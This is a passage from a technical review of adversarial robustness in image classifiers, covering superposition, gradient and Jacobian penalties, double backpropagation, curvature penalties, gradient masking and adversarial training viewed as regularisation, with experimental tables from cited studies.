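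The fragile patterns therefore include more than fine texture, and which ones matter depends on both the architecture and the data. Blurring the input is also a doubtful defence for convolutional networks, because an attacker who knew about the blur could concentrate on the frequencies that remain.

### Features that share neurons

A pattern may also be robust in the image but become fragile through the way a network encodes it. In a layer of m neurons, a feature such as "has wheels" often corresponds to a direction in m-dimensional space. At most m directions can be at right angles to each other, so a network that represents more features than this has to let some of them overlap. Researchers call this superposition. If vᵢ is the direction of feature i, with length 1, and aᵢ is its strength, then reading off feature j gives

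aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ), summed over all i other than j.

The sum is interference from the other features. It stays small on ordinary images because few features are active at once. An attacker can activate many features slightly, choosing the direction of each so that they all push feature j the same way. These small effects add up, much as tiny pixel changes do in a linear model.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They trained toy networks to pass 100 features through 20 neurons and recover them. When the features were made rarer, the networks packed more of them in and were generally easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced superposition. This account is also consistent with the wrong-label experiment,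 because the perturbations would consist of interfering combinations of useful features, from which another network can learn.

The evidence from real networks is weaker. Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in a ResNet18, so they used sparse autoencoders, which are trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few features at a time. The autoencoders did this better on more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as less superposition, though adversarial training might simplify the activations in other ways. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a conflicting result by Bereska and colleagues, whose measure of the number of features could increase as robustness improved.

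Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, directly varied how tightly features were packed into a layer. In a synthetic task with a layer of two neurons, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% with two classes to 11.1% with eight. When the layer had as many neurons as there were classes, the class directions became orthogonal and all 1,000 attacks failed. They then added a narrow layer just before the output scores of vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. With two neurons in this layer, the overlaps between class directions predicted an attack's side effects on the other eight classes with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.16 for ten neurons.

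However, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that the transformers' robustness stayed about equally low at every width. Overlap between the class directions shaped the attacks, but removing most of that overlap did not stop them, though features in earlier layers may still have overlapped. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

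### A tilted boundary

An older account by Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin has something in common with both main views. In *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, they study a linear classifier with score w·x + b. Let i and j be the average images of two equally large classes, and θ the angle between w and the line from i to j. The average distance from the training images to the boundary, counted as negative for misclassified images, is

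½‖j − i‖ cos θ.

At θ = 0, the boundary is perpendicular to the line between the averages, and an attacker has to move a typical image half the length of that line. As θ approaches 90°, the distance the attacker has to move the image shrinks to zero, even though the classifier may still separate the training images.

Tanay and Griffin trained support vector machines on pairs of MNIST digits with a penalty λ‖w‖². With a small λ, the boundary tilted towards directions in which the images hardly vary, which let it fit a few difficult training examples. A large λ prevented this tilt. The penalty works because the loss depends on each image's distance to the boundary multiplied by ‖w‖. When ‖w‖ is large, essentially only misclassified images add to the loss, but when ‖w‖ is small, every image reduces the loss in proportion to its distance, so training maximises the average distance.

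They attribute the tilt to overfitting, as the classical view would. But if the classes really differ along a direction of low variance, the most accurate boundary also tilts. Such a difference is a useful but fragile pattern in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues.

An example with two input numbers illustrates both cases. The first number averages +1 for dogs and −1 for lorries, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. The second has a standard deviation of only 0.01. In one case, it averages +0.02 for dogs and −0.02 for lorries, so it predicts the class better than the first number does. In the other, it is noise, but by chance it averages ±0.005 in a small training set. Regularised least squares gives each number a weight proportional to its average for dogs divided by (variance + λ).

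| Second number | λ | Accuracy on new images | Distance from a class average to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts the class | 0 | 98.7% | 0.025 |
| Predicts the class | 0.01 | 85.1% | 0.47 |
| Pure noise | 0 | 81.4% | 0.020 |
| Pure noise | 0.01 | 84.1% | 0.89 |

Without the penalty, the two classifiers are about equally vulnerable to small input perturbations. The penalty makes both much more stable, but it lowers accuracy by 13.6 points where the fragile number was informative and raises it by 2.7 points where that number was noise.

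In deep networks, a weight penalty may not have the same effect. Stevinson and colleagues found that stronger weight penalties compressed a vision transformer's representation into fewer dimensions, and that attacks then followed the overlaps between classes more closely. They suggest that these penalties can create vulnerability, but the experiment measured the structure of the attacks rather than robust accuracy.

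### What a smoothness penalty should cost

If a network's roughness is unnecessary, a moderate penalty on the slope of the learned function should leave accuracy unchanged or improve it. Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, report a similar result for small, fully connected networks. They trained each layer to control the ratio of the distances between classes to the distances within them. Accuracy was similar to that of ordinary training and fell more slowly under attack. However, their main attack was the single-step fast gradient sign method, and a stronger attack might have removed this advantage.

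If the fragile patterns are useful, making a network less sensitive to them should lower its accuracy. Adversarial training lowered accuracy by 4.4 points in the experiment of Ilyas and colleagues. Even so, a penalty could leave accuracy unchanged if the robust patterns are sufficient on their own. Ilyas and colleagues describe a task in which ordinary training settles on a fragile classifier although another is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Superposition also predicts a drop in accuracy, because a network that has to keep its features from overlapping can represent fewer of them, but the drop should be smaller in a wider network.

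## Does penalising the input gradient make a network stable?

The most direct descendant of Tikhonov's method adds a charge for steepness to the training loss. Training then minimises

average loss on the examples + λ × (a measure of the size of the input gradient),

where a larger λ buys a smoother function at the price of a worse fit. Finlay and colleagues describe a family of such penalties, which differ in how they combine the slopes at different inputs. The average squared slope gives Tikhonov regularisation, the average slope gives total-variation regularisation, and the largest slope gives Lipschitz regularisation. The last name is apt because, on a convex set of inputs, the largest slope of a function equals its Lipschitz constant.

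Suppose a score has to rise from −1 to +1 between x = 0 and x = 1. It can rise evenly over the whole interval, or rise within one hundredth of it and stay flat elsewhere.

| Penalty | Classical name | Even rise | Abrupt rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average squared slope | Tikhonov | 4 | 400 |
| Average slope | Total variation | 2 | 2 |
| Largest slope | Lipschitz | 2 | 200 |

Total variation discourages a score from going up and down repeatedly, but not from rising sharply. The squared penalty does discourage sharp rises here, but it loses much of this effect when there are many input numbers. If the score dips from +1 to −1 inside a small ball of radius r in n dimensions, the slope there is about 2/r. The ball's volume is proportional to rⁿ, so the dip adds an amount proportional to rⁿ⁻² to the average squared slope. For a CIFAR-10 image, with n = 3,072, halving the radius makes the dip twice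 as steep and divides its contribution by 2³⁰⁷⁰. Only the penalty on the largest slope rules out such dips.

However, nobody can compute the largest slope over all possible inputs. Finlay and colleagues instead take the gradient at each image in a batch, the small group of examples used for one weight update, and use the average or maximum. They warn that the largest slope at the training images can grossly underestimate the true Lipschitz constant.

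To defend against attacks, researchers usually penalise the gradient of the loss, measured in the norm dual to the one that bounds the perturbation. This is the ℓ1 norm for ℓ∞ attacks, as in the first-order approximation of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, and the ℓ2 norm for ℓ2 attacks.

### Training with noise

Adding random noise to the training inputs has almost the same effect as the squared penalty, provided the noise is small. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, derived this for networks trained on squared error. Let f(x) be the network's output, y the label, and ξ the noise, with mean zero, variance η² in every coordinate and no correlation between coordinates. For small ξ,

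f(x + ξ) ≈ f(x) + ξ·∇f(x) + ½ ξᵀHξ,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of f. Subtracting y, squaring and averaging over the noise gives

(f(x) − y)² + η²‖∇f(x)‖² + η²(f(x) − y)·Δf(x),

where Δf is the sum of the second derivatives ∂²f/∂xᵢ². The middle term is the Tikhonov penalty, with λ = η². The last term is a nuisance, because it can be negative and nothing obvious bounds it from below.

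Bishop showed that the last term drops out at the minimum. The function that minimises the noisy objective equals the average label for each x, plus a correction of order η². The difference f(x) − y, averaged over the labels at x, is therefore also of order η², which makes the last term of order η⁴. Individual labels may still lie far from f(x), since the term depends only on their average. For a linear function, H is zero and the equivalence is exact for noise of any size.

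For other functions, the result requires noise small enough for the quadratic approximation to hold and a network flexible enough to reach the average label. Bishop also assumes the limit of a large dataset. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per value moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 5.5 in ℓ2 norm, nearly 80 times the distance at which Brau and colleagues found the decision boundary of a trained network, so the quadratic approximation may be poor. With a finite number of distinct images, a very flexible function can match every label and have zero slope at every image, which makes the penalty zero however steep the function is in between. Noisy copies of the images would partly reveal that steepness.

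Classifiers normally use cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the probability given to the correct class shrinks. For two classes, let a be the score and p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) the resulting probability. Bishop's penalty then becomes ½η²‖∇p‖²/(p(1 − p)), which is the same as

½η² · p(1 − p) · ‖∇a‖².

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the network gives both classes equal probability and 0.0099 when it is 99% confident. Training with small noise therefore barely limits the slope of the score on images the network classifies confidently. This may partly explain why training on random noise protects so little against attacks, as Goodfellow et al. and Sutton et al. found.

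### Double backpropagation

A designer can also put the penalty into the objective directly. Drucker and Le Cun (1992), in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, did this two decades before the discovery of adversarial examples. They wanted networks to do better on new data, and reasoned that small changes in an input should not change the output. The classical form of the method minimises

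ℓ(x) + λ‖∇ₓℓ(x)‖²,

where ℓ(x) is the loss at x. The difficulty is that training needs the derivative of this expression with respect to the weights, and the expression already contains a derivative. Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, breaks the calculation into four passes through the network:

1. A forward pass computes each layer's output and the loss.
2. A backward pass carries derivatives from the loss down to the input, which gives ∇ₓℓ and hence the penalty.
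3. Starting from the penalty, a third pass differentiates through the second one, moving from the input end up to the loss.
4. A fourth pass moves back down through the layers of the first, because the derivatives in the second pass depended on the values computed there.

A network with a single weight w shows why both of the extra passes are necessary. With the loss ½(wx − y)², the input gradient is w(wx − y) and the penalty is w²(wx − y)². Its derivative with respect to w is

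2w(wx − y)² + 2w²x(wx − y).

The left term comes from the factor w, which the backward pass introduced, and the right term comes from the error wx − y, which the forward pass computed.

For a network of L layers, Etmann counts 4L − 1 compute-heavy layer operations (matrix multiplications or convolutions) when training with an input-gradient penalty, compared with 2L − 1 in ordinary training. The penalty therefore roughly doubles training time in theory, and it requires more memory to store intermediate values.

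Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, avoid the nested derivative. They compute the input gradient once, scale it to a direction d of length 1, and then treat d as a constant. The penalty becomes

((ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x))/h)²,

with a small step h, which they set to 0.01. This expression contains only ordinary losses, so ordinary backpropagation can differentiate it. On networks of the size used for CIFAR-10, the shortcut ran about 50% faster than double backpropagation. It also changes the penalty slightly. If the slope along d is g and the second derivative is c, the quotient is about g + ½ch, so the shortcut penalises some upward curvature along with the slope.

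### Penalising every score

The gradient of the loss can be small even though the scores are steep. With cross-entropy and several classes,

∇ₓℓ = Jᵀ(p − e),

where p lists the predicted probabilities, e has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, and J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every score with respect to every input value. When the network is confident and correct, p − e is almost zero, and the loss is nearly flat whatever J is. A penalty on J itself closes this loophole. The usual choice is the squared Frobenius norm ‖J‖_F², the sum of the squares of all its entries.

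The exact penalty is expensive because it needs a separate double backpropagation for each class, and some image collections have 1,000 classes. Etmann found a way to save about a third of the work when the network uses ReLU, but the cost still grows with the number of classes. A random shortcut removes this growth. Draw a random vector v of length 1 with one entry per class, and take the input gradient of the weighted sum of scores v·f(x). With C classes,

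‖J‖_F² = C × average of ‖∇ₓ(v·f(x))‖² over all v.

One random v per image gives a noisy estimate, but the errors largely cancel over a batch. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) reports that this shortcut does not reduce accuracy, and that penalising the scores works somewhat better than penalising the probabilities. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) analyses the estimate in more detail. On handwritten digits, a single random v gave almost the same accuracy and Jacobian norm as the exact method.

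In those experiments, the penalty reduced the average Jacobian norm from 32.9 to 1.1 while accuracy on clean digits stayed at about 99%. An ordinary penalty on the weights reduced the norm only to 4.6. The networks with the Jacobian penalty also withstood random noise and several kinds of attack better than the others. This is better evidence of stability than the smaller norm, because rescaling the scores would also shrink the Jacobian without increasing the distance to the decision boundary.

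*Likelihood Landscapes* (2020) uses the same random shortcut for a variant that multiplies each class's row of J by that class's predicted probability. The penalty then falls mostly on the scores of classes with high predicted probability.

### Why a small gradient at the data is not enough

A gradient describes a function only very close to one point. Suppose a score is exactly 1 within 0.001 of a training image and then falls steeply, reaching −1 at a distance of 0.003. The gradient at the image is already zero, so a penalty cannot reduce it, but a perturbation of length 0.003 flips the label. *L 1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* (2019) repeats a similar objection from earlier work, that double backpropagation constrains a network only very near its training examples.

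Finlay and Oberman turn the objection into a condition that would suffice for stability. Let m(x) be the margin and ω(ε) the largest error that the straight-line approximation of the margin can make for any perturbation of size up to ε. A correct label cannot change within the budget if

m(x) > ε‖∇m(x)‖ + ω(ε),

with the gradient in the norm that matches the attack. A gradient penalty reduces the first term on the right. It can fail if it also shrinks the margin, or if ω(ε) is large. The second failure is hard to exclude because nobody can compute ω(ε) exactly for a realistic network. Finlay and Oberman estimated it statistically from samples, and on some test images the resulting bound turned out to be wrong.

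Small gradients also interfere with the attacks that researchers use to measure robustness. Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss. If that gradient is close to zero or points in a useless direction, the attack fails and the network appears robust even though adversarial examples exist nearby. Researchers call this gradient masking or gradient obfuscation.

Rescaling a network's scores can make the input gradient vanish without making the network more stable. Suppose the correct class leads by 200 in a two-class network. The gradient of the loss then contains a factor of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which a computer working in single precision rounds to zero, so a gradient attack has no direction in which to change the input. Dividing all the scores by 100 leaves every label unchanged, but the factor becomes about 0.12 and the attack works again. Defensive distillation, which trains a network with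 its scores divided by a constant called the temperature, failed in much this way. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* describes a distilled network that seemed to withstand gradient attacks until the attacker used a different temperature.

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) measured a milder case of the same effect in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*. A ten-step gradient attack on an ordinary ResNet-50 failed on only 0.25% of 10,000 ImageNet images. On those, the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient averaged 0.03, compared with about 3,000 where the attack succeeded. AutoAttack, which includes a method that needs no gradients, fooled the network on every image, so the tiny gradients had stopped one attack without making the network any more robust.

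Finlay and Oberman report that several defences based on keeping gradients small turned out to suffer from masking, and that researchers became sceptical of the whole approach. They therefore tested their own networks with four attacks, including one that uses only the predicted label, and recorded the closest adversarial example found by any of the attacks. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 with ReLU networks and ℓ∞ attacks.

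| Training | No attack | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.6% | 75.1% | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 |
| Adversarial, budget 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 |
| Adversarial, budget 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 |

The penalty certainly improves on ordinary training, and it takes half as long as adversarial training. Finlay and Oberman call the two methods competitive, but adversarial training with the smaller budget was more accurate than the stronger penalty in all three columns, and at 8/255 the best adversarially trained network was almost 13 points ahead.

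Their results on ImageNet were weaker. They counted a ResNet-50's prediction as correct if the right class was among its top five. Against attacks of size 2/255, the penalty raised this accuracy from 9.8% to 47.2%, but at 8/255 it raised it only from 1.1% to 4.1%. The test is slightly unfair to the penalty, because this network's penalty used the ℓ2 norm and the attacks were ℓ∞ attacks.

### Penalising curvature

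If the straight-line approximation is the weak point, one can penalise its error too. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) introduced a method called CURE for this purpose. Its penalty, as *The Dark Side* (2022) writes it in a study of machine learning for chip design, is

‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²,

where z is a direction related to the gradient and h is a small step. The difference between the two gradients is about h times the second derivatives of the loss along z, so a small penalty means that the gradient stays nearly constant over the step.

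A curvature penalty complements the gradient penalty but cannot fully replace it, since a steep linear function has no curvature. Even so, the 2018 paper reports robustness comparable to adversarial training with a curvature penalty. Its conclusion calls this somewhat surprising, because earlier work had attributed the vulnerability of networks to their being too linear. The two findings are compatible because linearity makes an attack easy to find, while upward curvature makes the loss rise faster than a linear approximation predicts for a given gradient at the image.

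A related method penalises departures from linearity at random points within the perturbation budget. It takes two perturbed copies of an image and compares the loss at a point between them with the value given by linear interpolation between their losses. This local linearity error covers a region around the image, whereas CURE measures one step in one direction. Both methods need extra gradients or network evaluations for every image.

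### A gradient penalty on ImageNet

According to Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, no earlier gradient penalty had been competitive with adversarial training on ImageNet. Their own penalty is one of the simplest possible. They minimise

0.8 · ℓ(x) + 1.2 · (ε/σ)‖∇ₓℓ(x)‖₁,

where ε = 4/255 and σ = 0.225 allows for the scaling of the pixel values, and they compute the derivative by double backpropagation. Training uses only unperturbed photographs. The network is a Swin transformer, a type of vision transformer, and starts from weights that someone had already trained in the ordinary way.

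They compared it with the best adversarial training recipe they knew, which attacks each training image in three gradient steps. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack, and the last column gives the time measured on the same eight processors.

| Training | No attack | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.75 |
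| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% | 2.94 |

The penalty achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training with 63% of the computation. The two were almost equal on smaller perturbations, although adversarial training might have done better if it had used perturbations of that size. Both methods lowered accuracy on clean photographs by 6 to 7 points, which fits the view that some of the fragile patterns in photographs are useful.

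Masked gradients have misled earlier evaluations, so the checks matter as much as the main result. Doubling the number of attack steps raised the attack's success rate by 0.02 percentage points, and adding attacks with other objectives raised it by 0.08. The researchers also tested the penalised network on adversarial examples made for the adversarially trained one. The penalised network classified 63.6% of these correctly, compared with 54% when the same attack used the penalised network's own gradients. If those gradients had been misleading, the examples made for the other network should have fooled it more often. Masking therefore looks unlikely, though no finite set of attacks can rule it out.

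The objection about points away from the data still explains much of the remaining gap. At the photographs, the penalised and adversarially trained networks had almost the same gradient and curvature. The loss gradient had an average ℓ2 norm of 0.31 in both, and the largest second derivative averaged 0.79 with the penalty and 0.75 with adversarial training. In the ordinary network these figures were about 29 and a million. Penalising the gradient alone therefore also removed nearly all the curvature at the photographs. But gradient and curvature rose faster in the penalised network when moving from a photograph towards its adversarial example, and its local linearity error was more than twice as large.

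Adversarial training computes the loss at the edge of the perturbation budget, so it can correct the network's behaviour there. Penalising the gradient at perturbed images has a similar effect. After a short round of this training, a network that had already been adversarially trained rose slightly, from 56.1% to 56.5%. However, this variant has to compute attacks during training, so it no longer saves time.

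The method also works on small images, with a similar shortfall in robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the penalised network had a robust accuracy of 39.6%, compared with 42.1% for the adversarially trained one. The penalised network was more accurate on clean images, at 77.7% compared with 69.8%.

### Why smooth activations matter

The formula for the penalty is very similar to earlier ones, so Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues looked for the difference in the networks. Swin transformers use GeLU, a rounded version of ReLU with no corner at zero. The researchers replaced the ReLU functions in a ResNet-50 with GeLU or with SiLU, another rounded version, and trained each network with both methods for 50 epochs. The robust accuracies are again for AutoAttack at 4/255.

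| Activation | Gradient penalty: no attack | Gradient penalty: attacked | Adversarial training: no attack | Adversarial training: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| GeLU | 60.3% | 30.0% | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% | 60.6% | 33.4% |

Changing the activation raised robust accuracy by about 23 points with the penalty and by only 1 or 2 points with adversarial training. The ReLU network failed to fit the training images, which suggests a problem with the optimisation, not just a network that is flat at those images and steep elsewhere.

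A single neuron with output a·ReLU(wx + b) has slope aw when wx + b is positive and 0 otherwise, so the penalty, its squared slope, is either a²w² or 0. Changing the bias b affects the penalty only when the neuron switches on or off, and then the penalty jumps. The derivative with respect to b is therefore zero almost everywhere and gives gradient descent no information about where the switch should be. Etmann proves more generally that in a ReLU network with a penalty on the gradient of its scores, the derivative of the penalty with respect to every bias is zero. (A penalty on the gradient of the loss does depend on the biases, through the predicted probabilities, but it also has jumps.) With a smooth activation g, the slope is aw·g′(wx + b), which changes gradually with b.

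Etmann judged the jumps to be a minor problem because training averages the penalty over a batch, which smooths them out, and supported this with a toy network that learned a sine curve from 1,500 points. However, averaging smooths the objective without correcting the derivative that the optimiser receives. In the single-neuron example, with inputs spread over an interval, the average penalty is a²w² times the share of inputs for which the neuron is on, which changes smoothly with b. But backpropagation averages the derivatives with respect to b for the individual inputs, and each of those is zero. The error may be harmless with a weak penalty, but the ImageNet experiment needed a strong one.

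This may also be one reason Finlay and Oberman had some success with ReLU networks. Their finite step from x to x + hd can cross a point where a neuron switches. The derivative of the penalty with respect to that neuron's bias is then generally nonzero, so the optimiser gets some information about where the switch should be. The penalty can still jump when a neuron switches at x itself, because the direction d changes there.

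Smooth activations were necessary in these experiments but not sufficient. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also needed an optimiser that adapts its step sizes and a very small initial learning rate, because the gradient norm changes drastically at the start of training. Without these, performance collapsed even on smooth networks. The researchers suggest that this may have contributed to the disappointing results of earlier studies.

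### The direction of the gradient

Gradient size may not be the only property that matters for robustness. In robust networks, the pixels with large gradients tend to lie along the edges of objects. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured a correlation between gradient size and edge strength of about +0.56 in both of the robust Swin transformers they tested and about −0.45 in the ordinary one. They then trained a network to align its class gradients with the edges in each image, without penalising the gradients' size. Its robust accuracy at 4/255 was 35.0%, about 60% of what adversarial training achieved. Training for edge alignment can therefore make a network more robust, although it may also have reduced the gradient's size indirectly.

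*DeepDefense* (Lin, Yeap and Kiringa, 2025) aligns gradients with the input and with the features inside the network. If the loss gradient points along the image x, a perturbation at right angles to x does not change the loss to first order. An attacker who moves along x mainly changes the image's contrast, which Lin and colleagues expect to be harmless. They report up to 15.2 points more accuracy than adversarial training under one gradient attack on CIFAR-10. This is weak evidence, because they used a small network and attacked only images that all the compared networks classified correctly. The alignment also generalised poorly. On a scale where 1 is perfect alignment, it scored about 0.94 on training images and about 0.54 on test images.

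### Gradient penalties in 2026

Current evidence suggests that, for networks with smooth activations, the gradient penalty can replace adversarial training, using less compute but giving slightly less robustness. The restriction to smooth activations matters less than it once did, because vision transformers commonly use GeLU, which is smooth. The penalty doesn't guarantee stability for any particular image, because it controls the gradient only at the training data.

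Related methods remain in use. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) estimates Jacobian penalties with random vectors drawn from both the input space and the score space. The random input vectors make it possible to penalise only the response to changes at right angles to the image vector.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) reports that explicitly controlling curvature still takes about four times as much computation as ordinary training. The paper aims to stabilise explanations, the maps that show which pixels influenced a prediction. Their stability depends on how quickly the gradient changes. Training with a larger learning rate reduced the curvature with almost no extra computation. This does not necessarily protect the predicted labels, because a function can have little curvature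 and still be steep.

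## Is adversarial training a smoothing penalty?

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained one transformer with a gradient penalty and another on attacked images, and the two models had almost the same gradient and curvature at the photographs. Theory predicts this similarity because the two methods minimise nearly the same quantity when the perturbation budget is small. The attack and the penalty are exactly equivalent for some linear models but not for deep networks at the usual budgets, and this difference probably explains much of adversarial training's lead over gradient penalties.

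### The min-max objective

Adversarial training minimises the largest loss L(x + δ, y; θ) that a perturbation δ within the budget can cause, averaged over the training examples. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) treated this min-max objective as two nested problems. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked images. If the loss stays small even at the true inner maximum, no perturbation within the budget can fool the network on those images.

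For a deep network, nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random point x′ within the budget and repeats the step

x′ ← Π(x′ + α·sign(∇ₓL(x′))).

Here α is a small step size, and Π moves any value that has changed by more than ε back to the limit. The fast gradient sign method is the special case of a single step of size ε from the image itself. After the search, training updates the weights as usual, but on x′ instead of x. A search with K steps makes training take roughly K times as much computation.

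Projected gradient descent (PGD) could easily miss the worst perturbation. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final perturbations were far apart, but their losses were nearly equal, with no outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD.

Later attacks have improved only slightly on PGD. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four adversarially trained ImageNet networks that misclassified more images under AutoAttack than under a 100-step PGD attack, by 1.6 to 4.3 percentage points.

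### What a small attack adds to the loss

When the perturbation budget is small, the loss is approximately linear in the perturbation δ, so L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ·g, where g is the input gradient. The attacker then only has to maximise δ·g.

Suppose an image has two values and the loss has gradient g = (3, −4). With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the best choice is δ = (0.1, −0.1), which raises the loss by 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, the budget times the ℓ1 norm of g (3 + 4 = 7). With an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, the best choice is δ = (0.06, −0.08), which points along the gradient and raises the loss by 0.5, the budget times the ℓ2 norm of g (5).

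In general, the dual norm ‖g‖_*, which the previous section used for gradient penalties, is the largest value of δ·g over all δ of size at most 1. The worst-case loss is therefore

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε‖∇ₓL(x)‖_*.

The right-hand side, averaged over the training images, is the ordinary loss plus a gradient penalty of strength ε. Because the penalty uses the gradient norm rather than the squared norm, Finlay and colleagues interpret one-step adversarial training as total-variation regularisation rather than Tikhonov regularisation.

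*On the Regularized Risk of Distributionally Robust Learning over Deep Neural Networks* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2021) proves that the error of this approximation is of order ε². The theorem assumes that the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input stay below a constant C for all weights. By Taylor's theorem, the error is then at most ½Cε², so weights that minimise one of the two objectives come within Cε² of the minimum of the other.

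How close the approximation is depends on C, which can be very large. If the loss curves most strongly along the gradient, the previous section's averages for the ordinary transformer imply that the curvature term exceeds the gradient term beyond an ℓ2 distance of 2 × 29/1,000,000, or about 0.00006. For the adversarially trained transformer, this distance is 2 × 0.31/0.75, or about 0.8. The approximation is poor for an ordinary network and much better for a robust one, because adversarial training removes most of the curvature.

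### Linear models

A linear model has no curvature, so one can work out the worst case exactly. In linear regression with weights β, let rᵢ = yᵢ − xᵢ·β be the error on example i. A perturbation within the budget can change this error by at most ε‖β‖_*, and the attacker chooses the sign that makes it larger. The adversarial training objective is therefore

(1/n) Σ (|rᵢ| + ε‖β‖_*)²,

which is the starting point of Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*.

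Expanding the square gives rᵢ² + 2ε|rᵢ|‖β‖_* + ε²‖β‖_*². For ℓ2 attacks, the last term is Tikhonov's penalty. For ℓ∞ attacks, the norm is the sum of the absolute weights, as in the lasso, which sets many weights to exactly zero. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that adversarial training has the same solutions as these classical methods, for a suitable λ, when the data are centred, the outputs are positive and the weights are small enough. On records of 442 diabetes patients, ℓ∞ adversarial training and the lasso found almost indistinguishable weights as the strength of regularisation varied.

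The middle term multiplies the penalty by the size of the error. If the noise in the outputs doubles, the errors roughly double and the penalty grows with them, so a good budget for ℓ∞ attacks does not depend on the noise level. By contrast, lasso theory requires a λ proportional to the noise.

It also follows that a small budget may have no smoothing effect. Take a single example with ‖x‖₂ = 1 and y = 1, and let the weights be a·x for some number a. Adversarial training minimises |1 − a| + ε|a|. The minimum is at a = 1, an exact fit, for every ε below 1, and at a = 0 for every ε above 1. Tikhonov's penalty gives a = 1/(1 + λ), which shrinks gradually as λ grows.

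Ribeiro and colleagues prove the same for any model that has more weights than examples and can fit them exactly. Training with any attack budget below a certain threshold produces exactly the smallest-norm model that fits the data. For ℓ2 norms, this model can be very sensitive when the labels are noisy, as an earlier section described. Training against ℓ2 attacks with a budget below the threshold therefore gives no more stability than Tikhonov's method does as its penalty approaches zero.

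For classification, the best-known exact result predates the discovery of adversarial examples in deep networks. A support vector machine with weights w and offset b minimises the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)), plus a penalty on the size of w. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, prove that minimising

Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)) + c‖w‖_*

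is the same as minimising the worst-case hinge loss without any penalty, when an attacker may perturb the training examples by a total of c.

The proof starts from the fact that moving an example by a distance t raises its hinge loss by at most t‖w‖_*. An attacker with a total budget of c can therefore add at most c‖w‖_*, and achieves this by using the whole budget on one misclassified example. The theorem assumes that no linear classifier separates the classes, so such an example always exists. The result also holds for kernel machines if the attacker perturbs Φ(x), the function that represents x, instead of x. With a Gaussian kernel, however, the training examples are always separable, and the penalty is then only an upper bound on the loss the attacker can add.

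Adversarial training normally gives every example its own budget, which changes the result. The general theorem of Ribeiro and colleagues then gives a hinge loss of

max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖_*),

so the penalty moves inside the loss. With ‖w‖_* = 2 and ε = 0.1, an example has to reach a score of 1.2 on the correct side instead of 1 to avoid any loss. An example that already scores 3 adds nothing, however large its share of the penalty would have been in the shared-budget version. The cost of steepness thus depends on how many examples lie near the boundary.

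### The length of the decision boundary

The same dependence appears for classifiers of any shape if one counts errors instead of using a smooth loss. The gradient expansion is useless there, because the number of errors has zero slope almost everywhere and jumps at the boundary. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, found an exact replacement. An input counts as an error under attack if the classifier already gets it wrong, or if the classifier gets it right but the boundary is less than ε away. Therefore

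error under attack = ordinary error + share of inputs that are classified correctly and lie within ε of the boundary.

Bungert and colleagues write the last term as ε times a "nonlocal perimeter". The name fits because the inputs within ε of a boundary fill a strip with an area of roughly 2ε times the boundary's length.

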